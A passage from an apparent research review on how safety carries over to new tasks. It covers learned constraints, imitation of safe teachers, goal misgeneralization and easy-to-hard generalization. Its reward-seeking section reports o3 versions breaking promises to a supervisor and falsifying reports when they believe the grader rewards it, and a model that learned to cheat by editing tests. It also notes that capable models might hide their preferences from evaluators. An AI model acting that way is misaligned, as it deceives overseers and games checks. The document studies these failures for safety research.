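A simpler method learns a correction to the reward, such as a penalty for entering the middle cell, that makes the expert's behavior optimal without a separate constraint. Hugessen and colleagues found that this worked as well as ICRL in the training environment. Yue and colleagues show that it also needs less data. Their upper bound on the number of samples is larger for ICRL by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or about 11 with the grid's discount of γ = 0.7.

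The correction is less reliable in a new environment. On the grid, the agent decides whether to turn aside just below the middle cell, where going straight is worth 4.9 points and the detour 2.4. A penalty of 3 reduces the direct route to 1.9, so the agent takes the detour. If the goal is worth 20 points instead, the direct route is worth 9.8 − 3 = 6.8 and the detour 4.8, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. The penalty fails this way whenever the goal is worth more than about 12 points, whereas a hard constraint rules out the cell whatever the reward.

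Yue and colleagues compared corrected rewards with learned constraints on four larger grids, where the goal was worth 2 to 15 times as much and the agent's moves went wrong twice as often. Corrected rewards led to violations on all four grids, while agents with learned constraints were safe and about as successful as the expert. In a separate test that changed only the reward on one grid, the corrected reward was still safe at 1.4 times the original value but not at 1.6, while the constraint was safe at every value up to 2. On a simulated two-legged robot, a 10% increase in reward and some noise in the robot's observations were enough to make the corrected reward unsafe, and the constraint transferred better.

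Developers could choose a larger penalty, but they would have to know how much more tempting the new task will be. A constraint is also less robust if it allows a limited amount of harm. In another of the paper's examples, entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8. The learner infers a cost of 0.85, which is enough to keep the agent out. In the new environment, the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The agent now expects a cost of 0.765 and goes in, although the true expected cost is 0.9. (These figures leave out the discount, which changes them all by the same factor.)

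Even for hard constraints, the safety guarantee covers only actions that are forbidden, and would otherwise be profitable, in both the old and new environments. A harder task may reward a shortcut that was never worth taking before. The expert would have avoided that shortcut even if it were safe, so the demonstrations are not evidence that it is dangerous.

Trying out such shortcuts could cause the failures that the constraint should prevent. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by learning a model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations and using it to generate hypothetical behavior that is close to the expert's but earns more reward. The learner treats this behavior as evidence of what is forbidden. In simulated control tasks, the resulting constraints were safer and took less data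 to learn than those from earlier methods that learn from fixed data. But the hypothetical behavior stays near the demonstrations, so it provides little evidence about dangers that arise only in very different tasks.

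## Copying a safe teacher on new tasks

A constraint model keeps the rule separate from the task. A simpler approach is to train a student to copy everything a safe teacher does on a range of tasks, and hope that it also acts safely on new ones. Slutzky and colleagues argue that this can fail even when the student copies the teacher almost perfectly in training, because how to do a task safely can depend on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all. A student may then learn enough to complete new tasks but still do them unsafely.

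### Avoiding risks and handling them

Slutzky and colleagues distinguish two notions of safety. Risk avoidance means staying out of dangerous situations, as when a drone keeps out of forbidden airspace. Risk handling means coping with problems that occur anyway, as when a gust pushes the drone off course and it still has to reach its target. Learned constraints address risk avoidance, while recovery policies are closer to risk handling.

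### How sharply the right controller changes

A controller is a rule that turns the current state into an action. The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply the right controller changes when the task changes a little. If the constant is 2, changing the task by 0.1 changes the right controller by at most 0.2.

When a drone can fly straight to its target, moving the target slightly to the left also moves the best route slightly to the left. But if a forbidden cube is in the way, a tiny movement of the target can switch the best route from one side of the cube to the other. The right actions then change sharply although the task is almost the same, so no finite Lipschitz constant can bound how much the actions change relative to the task.

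Sharp changes matter because the student has to handle tasks that fall between its training tasks. If the nearest training task is a distance d away and the Lipschitz constant is L, reusing that task's controller gives an error of at most L × d. If L doubles, the training tasks have to be twice as close together to give the same guarantee. For tasks that vary in 10 independent ways, that takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many training tasks.

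### The theorem

The theorem is about a simple kind of system, in which the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

Here x lists how far the system is from where it should be, u is the action and w is an outside disturbance. The matrix A describes how much of a deviation persists by itself, while B and D describe the effects of actions and disturbances. Each step adds a penalty of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q sets how much each kind of deviation matters and R sets the penalty for acting. Q defines the task, and everything else stays the same across tasks.

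The careless controller minimizes the total cost as if there were no disturbances. The safe controller minimizes the harm that the worst possible disturbance of a given size can do, so this is a case of risk handling. Theorem 1 compares the Lipschitz constants of the two maps from tasks to controllers:

Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(careless)

The norm ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector. The theorem needs three assumptions:

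1. **Stability margin.** ‖A‖ is below a limit that depends on B and R, so deviations shrink quickly without any control.
2. **Symmetric, commuting matrices.** A, B, D and R are symmetric, and the order in which they are multiplied makes no difference. The proof can then split the system into separate one-dimensional problems.
3. **Alignment regularity.** The alignment factor α is at most 1. It equals 1 if deviations persist most, actions have the most effect and acting costs least all in the same direction. In at least one direction that determines α, neither A nor D may be zero.

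If B, R and α all equal 1, the theorem guarantees that the safe map is at least 1/(6‖A‖) times as sharp as the careless one. This factor is about 1.7 at ‖A‖ = 0.1, but about 0.83 at ‖A‖ = 0.2, where the theorem no longer guarantees a gap. For the same values of B, R and α, the stability margin requires ‖A‖ to be below about 0.26, so when ‖A‖ is between about 0.17 and 0.26, the theorem applies but does not show that safety is harder.

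But the guarantee is loose, as the exact solution in one dimension shows. Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and let A be 0.1, so that nine-tenths of any deviation disappears by itself at each step. The careless controller has little left to correct, whatever the task, and its Lipschitz constant is 0.1/(1 − 0.1²), or about 0.10. The safe controller has to allow for a steady disturbance, such as a draught from an open window. How strongly it should counteract this depends directly on Q, and its constant is 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11. The true ratio of the safe controller's constant to the careless one's is therefore 11. At A = 0.2 the ratio is 6, although the theorem guarantees only 0.83.

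Slutzky and colleagues also estimated the ratio on random systems with four and eight dimensions, including systems that violated the assumptions. The ratio was consistently above 1.

### Three experiments

The researchers then trained students to copy either a safe or a careless teacher and compared their errors on familiar and new tasks.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
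|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, exact controllers | Careless | 13 | 14 |
| | Safe | 1.2 | 1,266 |
| Linear control, sampled actions | Careless | 1.4 | 34 |
| | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Drone | Careless | 0.3 | 25 |
| | Safe (risk avoidance) | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Safe (risk handling) | 0.7 | 194 |
| Customer records | Careless | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

For linear control and the drone, the error is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, relative to the size of the teacher's output and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 1,266 therefore means a relative squared difference of 12.7%, and an error of 14 means 0.14%.

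In the first linear experiment, the student learned from the teacher's exact controller for each of 64,000 training tasks, as if it had watched the teacher for an unlimited time, which Slutzky and colleagues call the infinite-sample case. The safe student fitted its training tasks better than the careless student did, but its error on new tasks was about 90 times the careless student's. In a version with 20 dimensions instead of 10, the safe student's training error was also higher, at 188 compared with 46 for the careless student.

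The drone had two seconds to fly to a target. For risk avoidance, the researchers placed 25 forbidden cubes in its airspace, and for risk handling they pushed it with forces of up to 20% of its weight. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and were tested on 10 others. All of them did much worse on the new targets, but the safe students' errors were about six and eight times as large as the careless student's.

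In the third experiment, GPT-5.2 created and updated customer records in a browser. The safe version had rules in its prompt, such as to notify the user before saving personal information and to give a warning before entering a phone number that did not have 10 digits. The student, a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters, learned from 168 runs on 24 kinds of task, then faced 6 new kinds. It was not shown the rules, so it had to infer them from what the teacher did. When it copied the careless version, it did almost as well on new tasks as on old ones. When it copied the safe version, its error rose by more than nine percentage points on the new tasks.

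### Distance from the teacher and actual harm

These errors measure distance from the teacher, not harm. A drone that passes a cube on the opposite side from its teacher has a large error but is safe, while a student that copies the careless teacher exactly has no error but may fly straight through the cubes. We therefore can't tell from these errors how often the safe students broke the rules, or whether they were less safe than the careless students, though they probably weren't.

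Another problem with the customer-record figures is that the researchers counted an action as wrong unless it matched the teacher's text exactly. Warnings are free text, so a correct warning in different words counted as an error. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the careless teacher took 2,349, and most of the extra 324 were presumably warnings. Those 324 actions are 12% of the safe teacher's total, so differences in wording could account for much of the nine-point gap. The researchers also wrote an automatic check for rule violations, but the student scores they report are based on exact matches.

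Distance can also understate the danger, because Slutzky and colleagues scored the students on situations from the teacher's own runs. When a student acts for itself, its errors can grow as they lead it away from those situations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this can happen even in systems where the effects of a disturbance die away quickly. If the student is smooth and has no randomness, its error in use can exceed its error on the teacher's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Students can avoid this growth in error if they are more complex or if the teacher demonstrated a wide enough spread of situations.

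*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) measured harm directly, by counting collisions among simulated agents. The researchers trained the agents' policy partly to copy a controller that a safety filter had corrected, then removed the filter. The agents had no collisions in the training setup of 3 agents and 4 obstacles. With 16 agents and no further training, 2% to 13% of episodes had a collision, while policies trained without this copying collided in every episode. So safety learned by copying a safe teacher can carry over to a harder task. Each agent saw only its own surroundings, which may have helped because they can look much the same with 3 agents or 16.

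In the same experiment, when the researchers gave more weight to reward and less to copying the teacher, the share of agents that reached their goals rose from 93.2% to as much as 97.9%. There were still no collisions in the training setting, which had 3 agents, but collisions became more frequent with 16 agents. A developer who tested only with 3 agents would have missed this increase.

### Sharpness as a stand-in for difficulty

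The theorem shows that the safe map is sharper. Slutzky and colleagues rely on earlier research to link sharpness to poor generalization, but the link is imperfect. In the room example with A = 0.1, the strength of the safe controller rises steadily until Q reaches 0.09 and then stays at 0.1. A neural network could learn these two straight lines from a few examples, even though the map is 11 times as sharp as the careless one.

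Networks can also learn functions with jumps. *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively* (2018) proved that networks learn functions made of smooth pieces at the best possible rate. *Deep Neural Networks are Adaptive to Function Regularity and Data Distribution* (2024) tested networks on functions of one variable with up to seven jumps. According to its theory, the error on such functions falls almost as fast with more data as it would without the jumps.

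These results are less reassuring when tasks vary in many ways or examples are few. Each task in the ten-dimensional linear experiment is described by 55 independent numbers, and the drone students learned from only 30 targets. The safe controller must also guard against the worst disturbance, and a small change in the task may change which disturbance is worst. That could make the map hard to learn in a way the one-dimensional example does not show.

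The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for the claim that safety is harder to carry over. However, the researchers found each safe linear controller by an approximate numerical search. The student could not have predicted errors in that search on new tasks, so any such errors would have added to the student's measured error.

### Other training methods and larger models

Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only imitation. But safety can also fail to carry over after reinforcement learning. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) used eight methods designed for safety to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met the safety limits on the training patients often broke them on new ones. The task was the same, but the dynamics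 changed because the new patients' bodies responded differently to insulin.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that uses a patient's history to forecast how each proposed action would affect their blood sugar. It makes actions with dangerous forecasts less likely and orders emergency carbohydrates if blood sugar falls too low. The shield increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13% to 14% for the stronger methods. The policy did not have to change, because the information about the new patient went into the forecast.

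Many researchers have held that language models tend to memorize when trained by imitation and generalize better when trained by reinforcement learning. Part of the difference may come from the training data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that imitation generalized as well as reinforcement learning when the amount of data was comparable, and better when the data also came from a careful mix of sources. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, 2025) found that varied instructions and written reasoning helped imitation carry over to harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes to push. The Llama student had neither advantage, since its prompts followed a single template and it copied actions without reasoning. Teaching it the reasons for the warnings as well might have helped.

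A larger student might also have done better. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models of four sizes on the same worked solutions to math problems. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, also improved at other subjects such as coding and science, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion, gained little or got worse, even at math. Slutzky and colleagues' student was smaller still. But size can't fully explain their result, because a student of the same size copied the careless teacher well on new tasks.

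Ren and colleagues also found that the math training improved models' reasoning but made them comply with harmful requests more often. Excuses such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 6% of responses before training and 67% after. When models trained on the same problems and answers without the long reasoning, the figure was 31%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to persist through obstacles and now treated their own refusals as obstacles. These results support the view that skills can carry over without safety. But the training data contained no safety lessons, so the experiment does not show how well a large student would copy a safe teacher.

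### Making the link between task and safety simpler

Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for ways to represent tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them. One way is to use a separate safety filter. In the drone experiment, the filter would need the locations of the forbidden cubes but not the drone's destination.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* makes a similar case for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. These robots usually learn by imitating demonstrations, and if the demonstrations contain no risky scenes, the robots may never learn what to do in one. Adding a safety rule to the instructions can have little effect on what they do.

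Filters don't always help much, however. Tabbara and colleagues used one filter for five tasks on each of several two-armed robots. It cut the average collision rate from 66% to 13% on one robot, but only from 61% to 57% on another, where it helped with just three of the five tasks.

Another option is to give the model written rules, so it does not have to infer them from examples. When Pham and colleagues added written policies to their guard's training, its score rose from 65 to 70 on a test with similar policies but barely changed on two other tests. One reason may be that a guard also has to work out which rule applies.

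In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to judge logs of an agent's work in two steps. The guard first reads the log and uses short descriptions to pick the relevant policies from a library. It then reads those policies in full and judges the log. During training, the researchers shuffled the library and added decoys so that the guard could not rely on a policy's name or position. Its average F1 score on six tests was 88, compared with 58 for the model it started from. A version trained without the selection step scored 86, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the training. A guard also has an easier job than an agent, because it only has to recognize unsafe actions, not find safe ones.

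*Learning When to Act or Refuse* trains an agent to make a plan, check whether the plan is safe, and then act or refuse. The agent learns from comparisons between pairs of complete runs, so it does not need a teacher to copy. On tests that differed from its training, harmful behavior fell by up to 50%, and the agent did harmless tasks as well as before or better.

In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) present an algorithm that starts from policies learned on the training tasks and refines them through practice on the new task. They prove that the agent stays safe throughout, and that no algorithm could manage with substantially less practice in the worst case. This could suit a robot that repeats a job many times, but it is little help with a task that the agent will attempt only once.

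## Agents that learn the wrong goal and still pass in training

Slutzky and colleagues' students made much larger errors on new tasks, so testing them there was enough to reveal the problem. An agent can also remain fully skilled on a new task but use its skill to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization and give the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

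### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably.

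The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles. It had apparently learned to go right, which in training had earned the same reward as getting the coin.

Such an agent still picks up many coins by accident, because they often lie in its path. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent ran past coins it could have collected, but a developer who saw only the 59% might conclude that it was trying to get the coin and often failing.

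### Two rules that agree in training

The general argument goes like this:

1. Two rules, such as "get the coin" and "go right", lead to the same actions in every training level.
2. They therefore earn the same reward in every training level. No score from those levels can show which rule an agent has learned, and training, which relies on the same scores, has no reason to prefer the intended one.
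3. The learner's own bias, meaning its tendency to pick up some patterns more easily than others, decides between them.
4. The difference appears only in situations where the rules lead to different actions, and the training levels include none.

Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't help, which is why even 100,000 were not enough. Testing on held-out levels won't reveal the problem if the coin is at the end of those too. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the distance D reflects this problem. If two rules agree on all the old tasks but disagree on half of the new ones, ½D is at least 50%, so the bound guarantees very little about the new tasks even after a perfect score on the old ones.

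Langosco and colleagues expect a learner to settle on the wrong rule when that rule is easier to learn than the right one, for example because it uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. In one experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in training had shown whether color or shape mattered, but the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

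An agent can learn a wrong rule even if that rule doesn't match the reward perfectly. In another maze, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Because of the same ambiguity, a model trained to report the truth might learn to report what a person would believe.

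### Why skill hides the failure

An agent with the wrong goal is harder to spot than one that has lost its skill on a new task, because it moves smoothly and purposefully instead of getting stuck or wandering about.

Langosco and colleagues used a statistical test to estimate the probability that an agent's path through a small grid was aimed at some goal, rather than produced by a fixed rule with no goal. The test gave a probability of 7% for an agent that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started from a new place. It gave 99.99% for an agent that went to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the same as for an agent that found the goal. The test therefore separates competent agents from incompetent ones without showing whether they are pursuing the intended goal.

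Skill also increases the harm an agent can do. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but Langosco and colleagues point out that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

A separate learned model may not catch the error. The CoinRun agents trained alongside a critic, which estimates future reward, not danger. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, with no clear difference between levels with and without a coin there. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The agent had learned to go right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned about the coin. A safety critic could make the same kind of mistake if something harmless always accompanied failure in its training data.

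### How much variety it took

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behavior when the coin wasn't in its usual place, and a larger share helped more.

Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels can be enough to teach the intended rule, because the intended and unintended rules earn the same reward in the other levels. The baseline agent in *CoinRun* missed about 45% of the moved coins. An agent with that miss rate would lose its reward in about 0.9% of all training levels. A developer watching the overall success rate would hardly notice such a small difference, but because it is consistent, it can favor the intended rule over millions of training steps.

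The varied training levels don't need to include every possible coin position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

But another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments needed more variety in training. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Widening the area where the cheese could appear during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer led exactly to the cheese. So 2% may not be enough for another task.

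Developers also need to know what to vary. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout, but only changing the coin's position helped. Alternatively, developers can let the agent discover the difference itself. *CoinRun* reports that an agent learned the intended goal when it kept learning in levels with moved coins, even though it received no reward information there.

### Models that learn to please their grader

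Language models trained by reinforcement learning can also learn the wrong goal and still score well in training. An automated grader scores their outputs, for example by running tests on the code they write. A model may learn to do what its developers intend or what the grader rewards, and both goals lead to the same output wherever the grader is right.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adapts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after stray text in the input described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

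Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that could cheat on a programming task but decides against it because a grader would probably catch it. That model is reward-seeking, but it is not reward hacking, and it writes the code the developers wanted. Conversely, a game-playing agent can exploit a flaw in its scoring without any concept of reward.

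To find out which rule a model has learned, Højmark and colleagues change what it believes about the grader. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and another party that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

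grader gap = R(grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f)

R is the share of programs written in style f. The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows the other party, and 0 if the documents affect neither copy.

The other party is included because a model may assume that users want whatever the grader wants, and so follow the grader's style in order to help users. The researchers used documents instead of describing the grader in a prompt, because models may disbelieve a prompt or recognize it as a test. In one such test, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

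Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It usually identified the party each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four coding tests, though less than before that training.

### A model that was honest when honesty paid

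The researchers then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those parties against each other, the gap between them changed little over training, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The increase was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some longer ones.

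Another experiment tested the model when honesty conflicted with finishing its task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could not complete its programming task without that tool. The table shows how often two versions of the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
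| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The documents made it more honest mainly when they led it to believe that honesty would be rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a test that tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports.

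An ordinary honesty test could easily miss this, because the late version would probably keep its promise and pass if it assumed that the test graded honesty. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

Reward-seeking can also carry over from one kind of task to another. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues' documents mentioned only coding style, not editing tests, yet the model's average grader gap on one style choice was 86 percentage points, up from 33 before the training. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

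The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked on this model. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean that the documents failed. The evidence so far shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not how often it does.

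### How a trait spreads in training

A trait can become more common in training even if nobody set out to reward it. It is enough that responses with the trait tend to earn more. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this. In a simple version, a training step multiplies the probability of each response by a factor w, which averages 1 over all responses. Then

change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z)

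z is 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the others. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. Suppose 20% of responses mention the grader and a training step multiplies the probability of each of those responses by 1.2. The average of w × z is then 0.24, so the covariance is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, and the share of responses that mention the grader rises from 20% to 24%.

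*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in a case where the reward depended only on an action's quality and the trait was correlated with quality. The equation tracked the trait's spread very well. A trait that was absent at the start could not spread, no matter how strong the correlation was.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

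Simple arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 rounds of training, split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 10,000 rounds of practice if there are 10 environments, and only 100 if there are 1,000. But a strategy that works in every environment, such as working out what the grader will reward, can improve in all 100,000 rounds however many environments there are.

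The essay argues from a toy model that compares reward-seeking with skills specific to each environment and lets both transfer between environments. A greater variety of environments makes reward-seeking more likely to win if it gives better results on average at the start and transfers at least as well as the specific skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to win. In the simplest version of the model, each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

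The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task by ordinary means does not help the model do it by reward-seeking. One commenter objects that motives specific to a situation might make the best strategies easier to find. If so, reward-seeking would have no advantage to begin with.

Højmark and colleagues' experiment compares earlier and later stages of one run, so it shows what happened with more training but doesn't test the hypothesis about variety in training.

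### When varied training helps

The usual advice to vary the training works when the wrong rule gets less reward on the added cases. In CoinRun, an agent that ran to the right lost points whenever it missed a moved coin. Kim and colleagues' ten maze tasks worked similarly, because a false wall in one task blocked a route that an expert used in another. Varied safety data can also help a language model that would otherwise learn too narrow a rule, such as refusing only requests with certain words.

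Adding more varied training cases doesn't lower the score of a model that seeks reward, as long as the model can tell what the grader rewards, because the grader also scores the new cases. If the grader is always right, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one get the same scores, so variety cannot separate them. If the grader sometimes makes mistakes that the model can predict, the reward-seeking model scores higher and training favors it. Accurate graders are also likely to be harder to write for a thousand kinds of task than for ten, so adding variety may add mistakes.

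But like reward-seeking, careful reasoning works everywhere, and doing what the user intends might too. More variety could favor either of these over narrow tricks. Reward-seeking should have less of an advantage where graders make few mistakes, or where their mistakes are so hard to predict that the best strategy is to do the task well.

More compute might not remove the risk. It would give each specific skill more practice, which weakens the arithmetic argument above. But the model in *Physics of RL* already assumes training continues until nothing more changes, and variety still favors reward-seeking in that model when the two conditions hold.

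Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking throughout training. A sudden rise in the grader gap could be a sign that the grader has begun to reward something developers did not intend. But the method depends on models believing the invented documents, and more capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their real preferences.

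## Answering and grading hard problems after training on easy ones

In many of the experiments so far, the new task was different from the old one but not clearly harder. Mathematics and science questions are better for testing the effect of difficulty because they have known answers and range from primary school to olympiad level. Researchers have used them to study easy-to-hard generalization in models that answer questions and models that grade the answers.

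People can label easy questions cheaply and reliably, while hard ones need experts, who also make mistakes. If training on easy questions is enough, developers can avoid much of the expense and error of labeling hard ones.

### How much of the benefit easy training gives

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested language models on hard questions after training them on easy examples, hard examples or none. To compare the three, they defined a measure called the supervision gap recovered:

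gap recovered = (Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained)

Each term is the model's accuracy on the same hard questions. Suppose a model scores 50% untrained, 78% after easy training and 80% after hard training. Hard training adds 30 points and easy training adds 28, so easy training recovers 28/30, or 93%, of the gap. A value of 100% means easy examples work as well as hard ones, and 0% means easy examples don't help.

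The questions came from four collections: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems. The researchers trained the models only lightly, either by putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt or by adjusting a small number of parameters using 160 examples. Their main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Training on easy questions usually closed between 70% and 100% of the gap.

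Training on easier examples recovered less when the gap in difficulty was wider. On college questions, training on eighth-grade science recovered 74%, while training on third-grade science recovered 57%.

Ten school questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge the model gained in its original training, and that this works much the same way at any difficulty. Learning the question format alone doesn't explain the result, because trivially simple examples in the same format had a different effect.

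Easy examples can even be the better training data. In one test, the researchers deliberately mislabeled some of the data, giving hard examples twice the error rate of easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the model did better on hard questions after training on easy examples than after training on hard ones.

A model can score high on this measure and still be unreliable. The model in the example above gets 22% of the hard questions wrong. The measure also compares it with a model trained on an equally small number of hard examples, which may be far from the best possible model. The researchers needed correct answers to measure this, so they could not test questions that nobody can answer. They also could not rule out that the models had already seen some of the test questions.

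### Ranking questions by which models get them right

A later study was less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how hard they are for language models, not for people. They collected published results for six sets of questions, each of which more than 4,000 models had attempted. They then fitted a formula from educational testing:

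P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

θ (theta) is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is one unit lower, about 27%. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models got which questions right.

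The researchers sorted each set into ten equal groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned a model on one group, tested it on the other nine, and repeated this for every group. They did this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Training on one group often helped with groups of similar difficulty, but the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group improved on the next easiest ones, but the improvement faded quickly in the harder half. When the gap was large, training sometimes made a model worse.

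Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. On a set of reasoning puzzles, models trained on the hardest groups got worse at the easy ones. So developers can't assume that a model that improves on the hardest problems also improves on simpler ones.

### Why the two studies disagree

One likely reason is how difficulty was measured. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues found that such measures were a poor match for how difficult problems are for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on arithmetic word problems but −0.08 on competition mathematics.

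If human labels had nothing to do with what models find hard, the sets labeled easy and hard would contain equally many questions that are hard for models. Training on either set would have the same effect, so easy training would recover about 100% of the gap. But this would not show that a model can learn from questions it finds easy and then answer ones it finds hard.

This can't be the whole explanation. In Hase and colleagues' tests, models did worse on questions that people find harder, so the difficulty labels carried some information. The researchers also got similar results with a model-based measure of difficulty.

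Across the studies, a wider gap in difficulty between training and test questions led to worse results. For several of their measures, Hase and colleagues counted the lowest 30% of questions as easy and the highest 30% as hard. Kordi and colleagues used groups of 10% each, so they could compare more extreme cases and see where the benefit faded.

Another possible reason is that the models differed in how much they had left to gain. Hase and colleagues' main model had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so a few examples could help it a lot. Kordi and colleagues used models that already had this training. On school science questions, training on one difficulty group hardly helped with any other. The learning may not have carried over, or the models may have had little left to learn, and comparing them with the same models before training on these questions does not show which. Kordi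 and colleagues also adjusted all of a model's parameters using only 117 science questions per group, which might have damaged the models.

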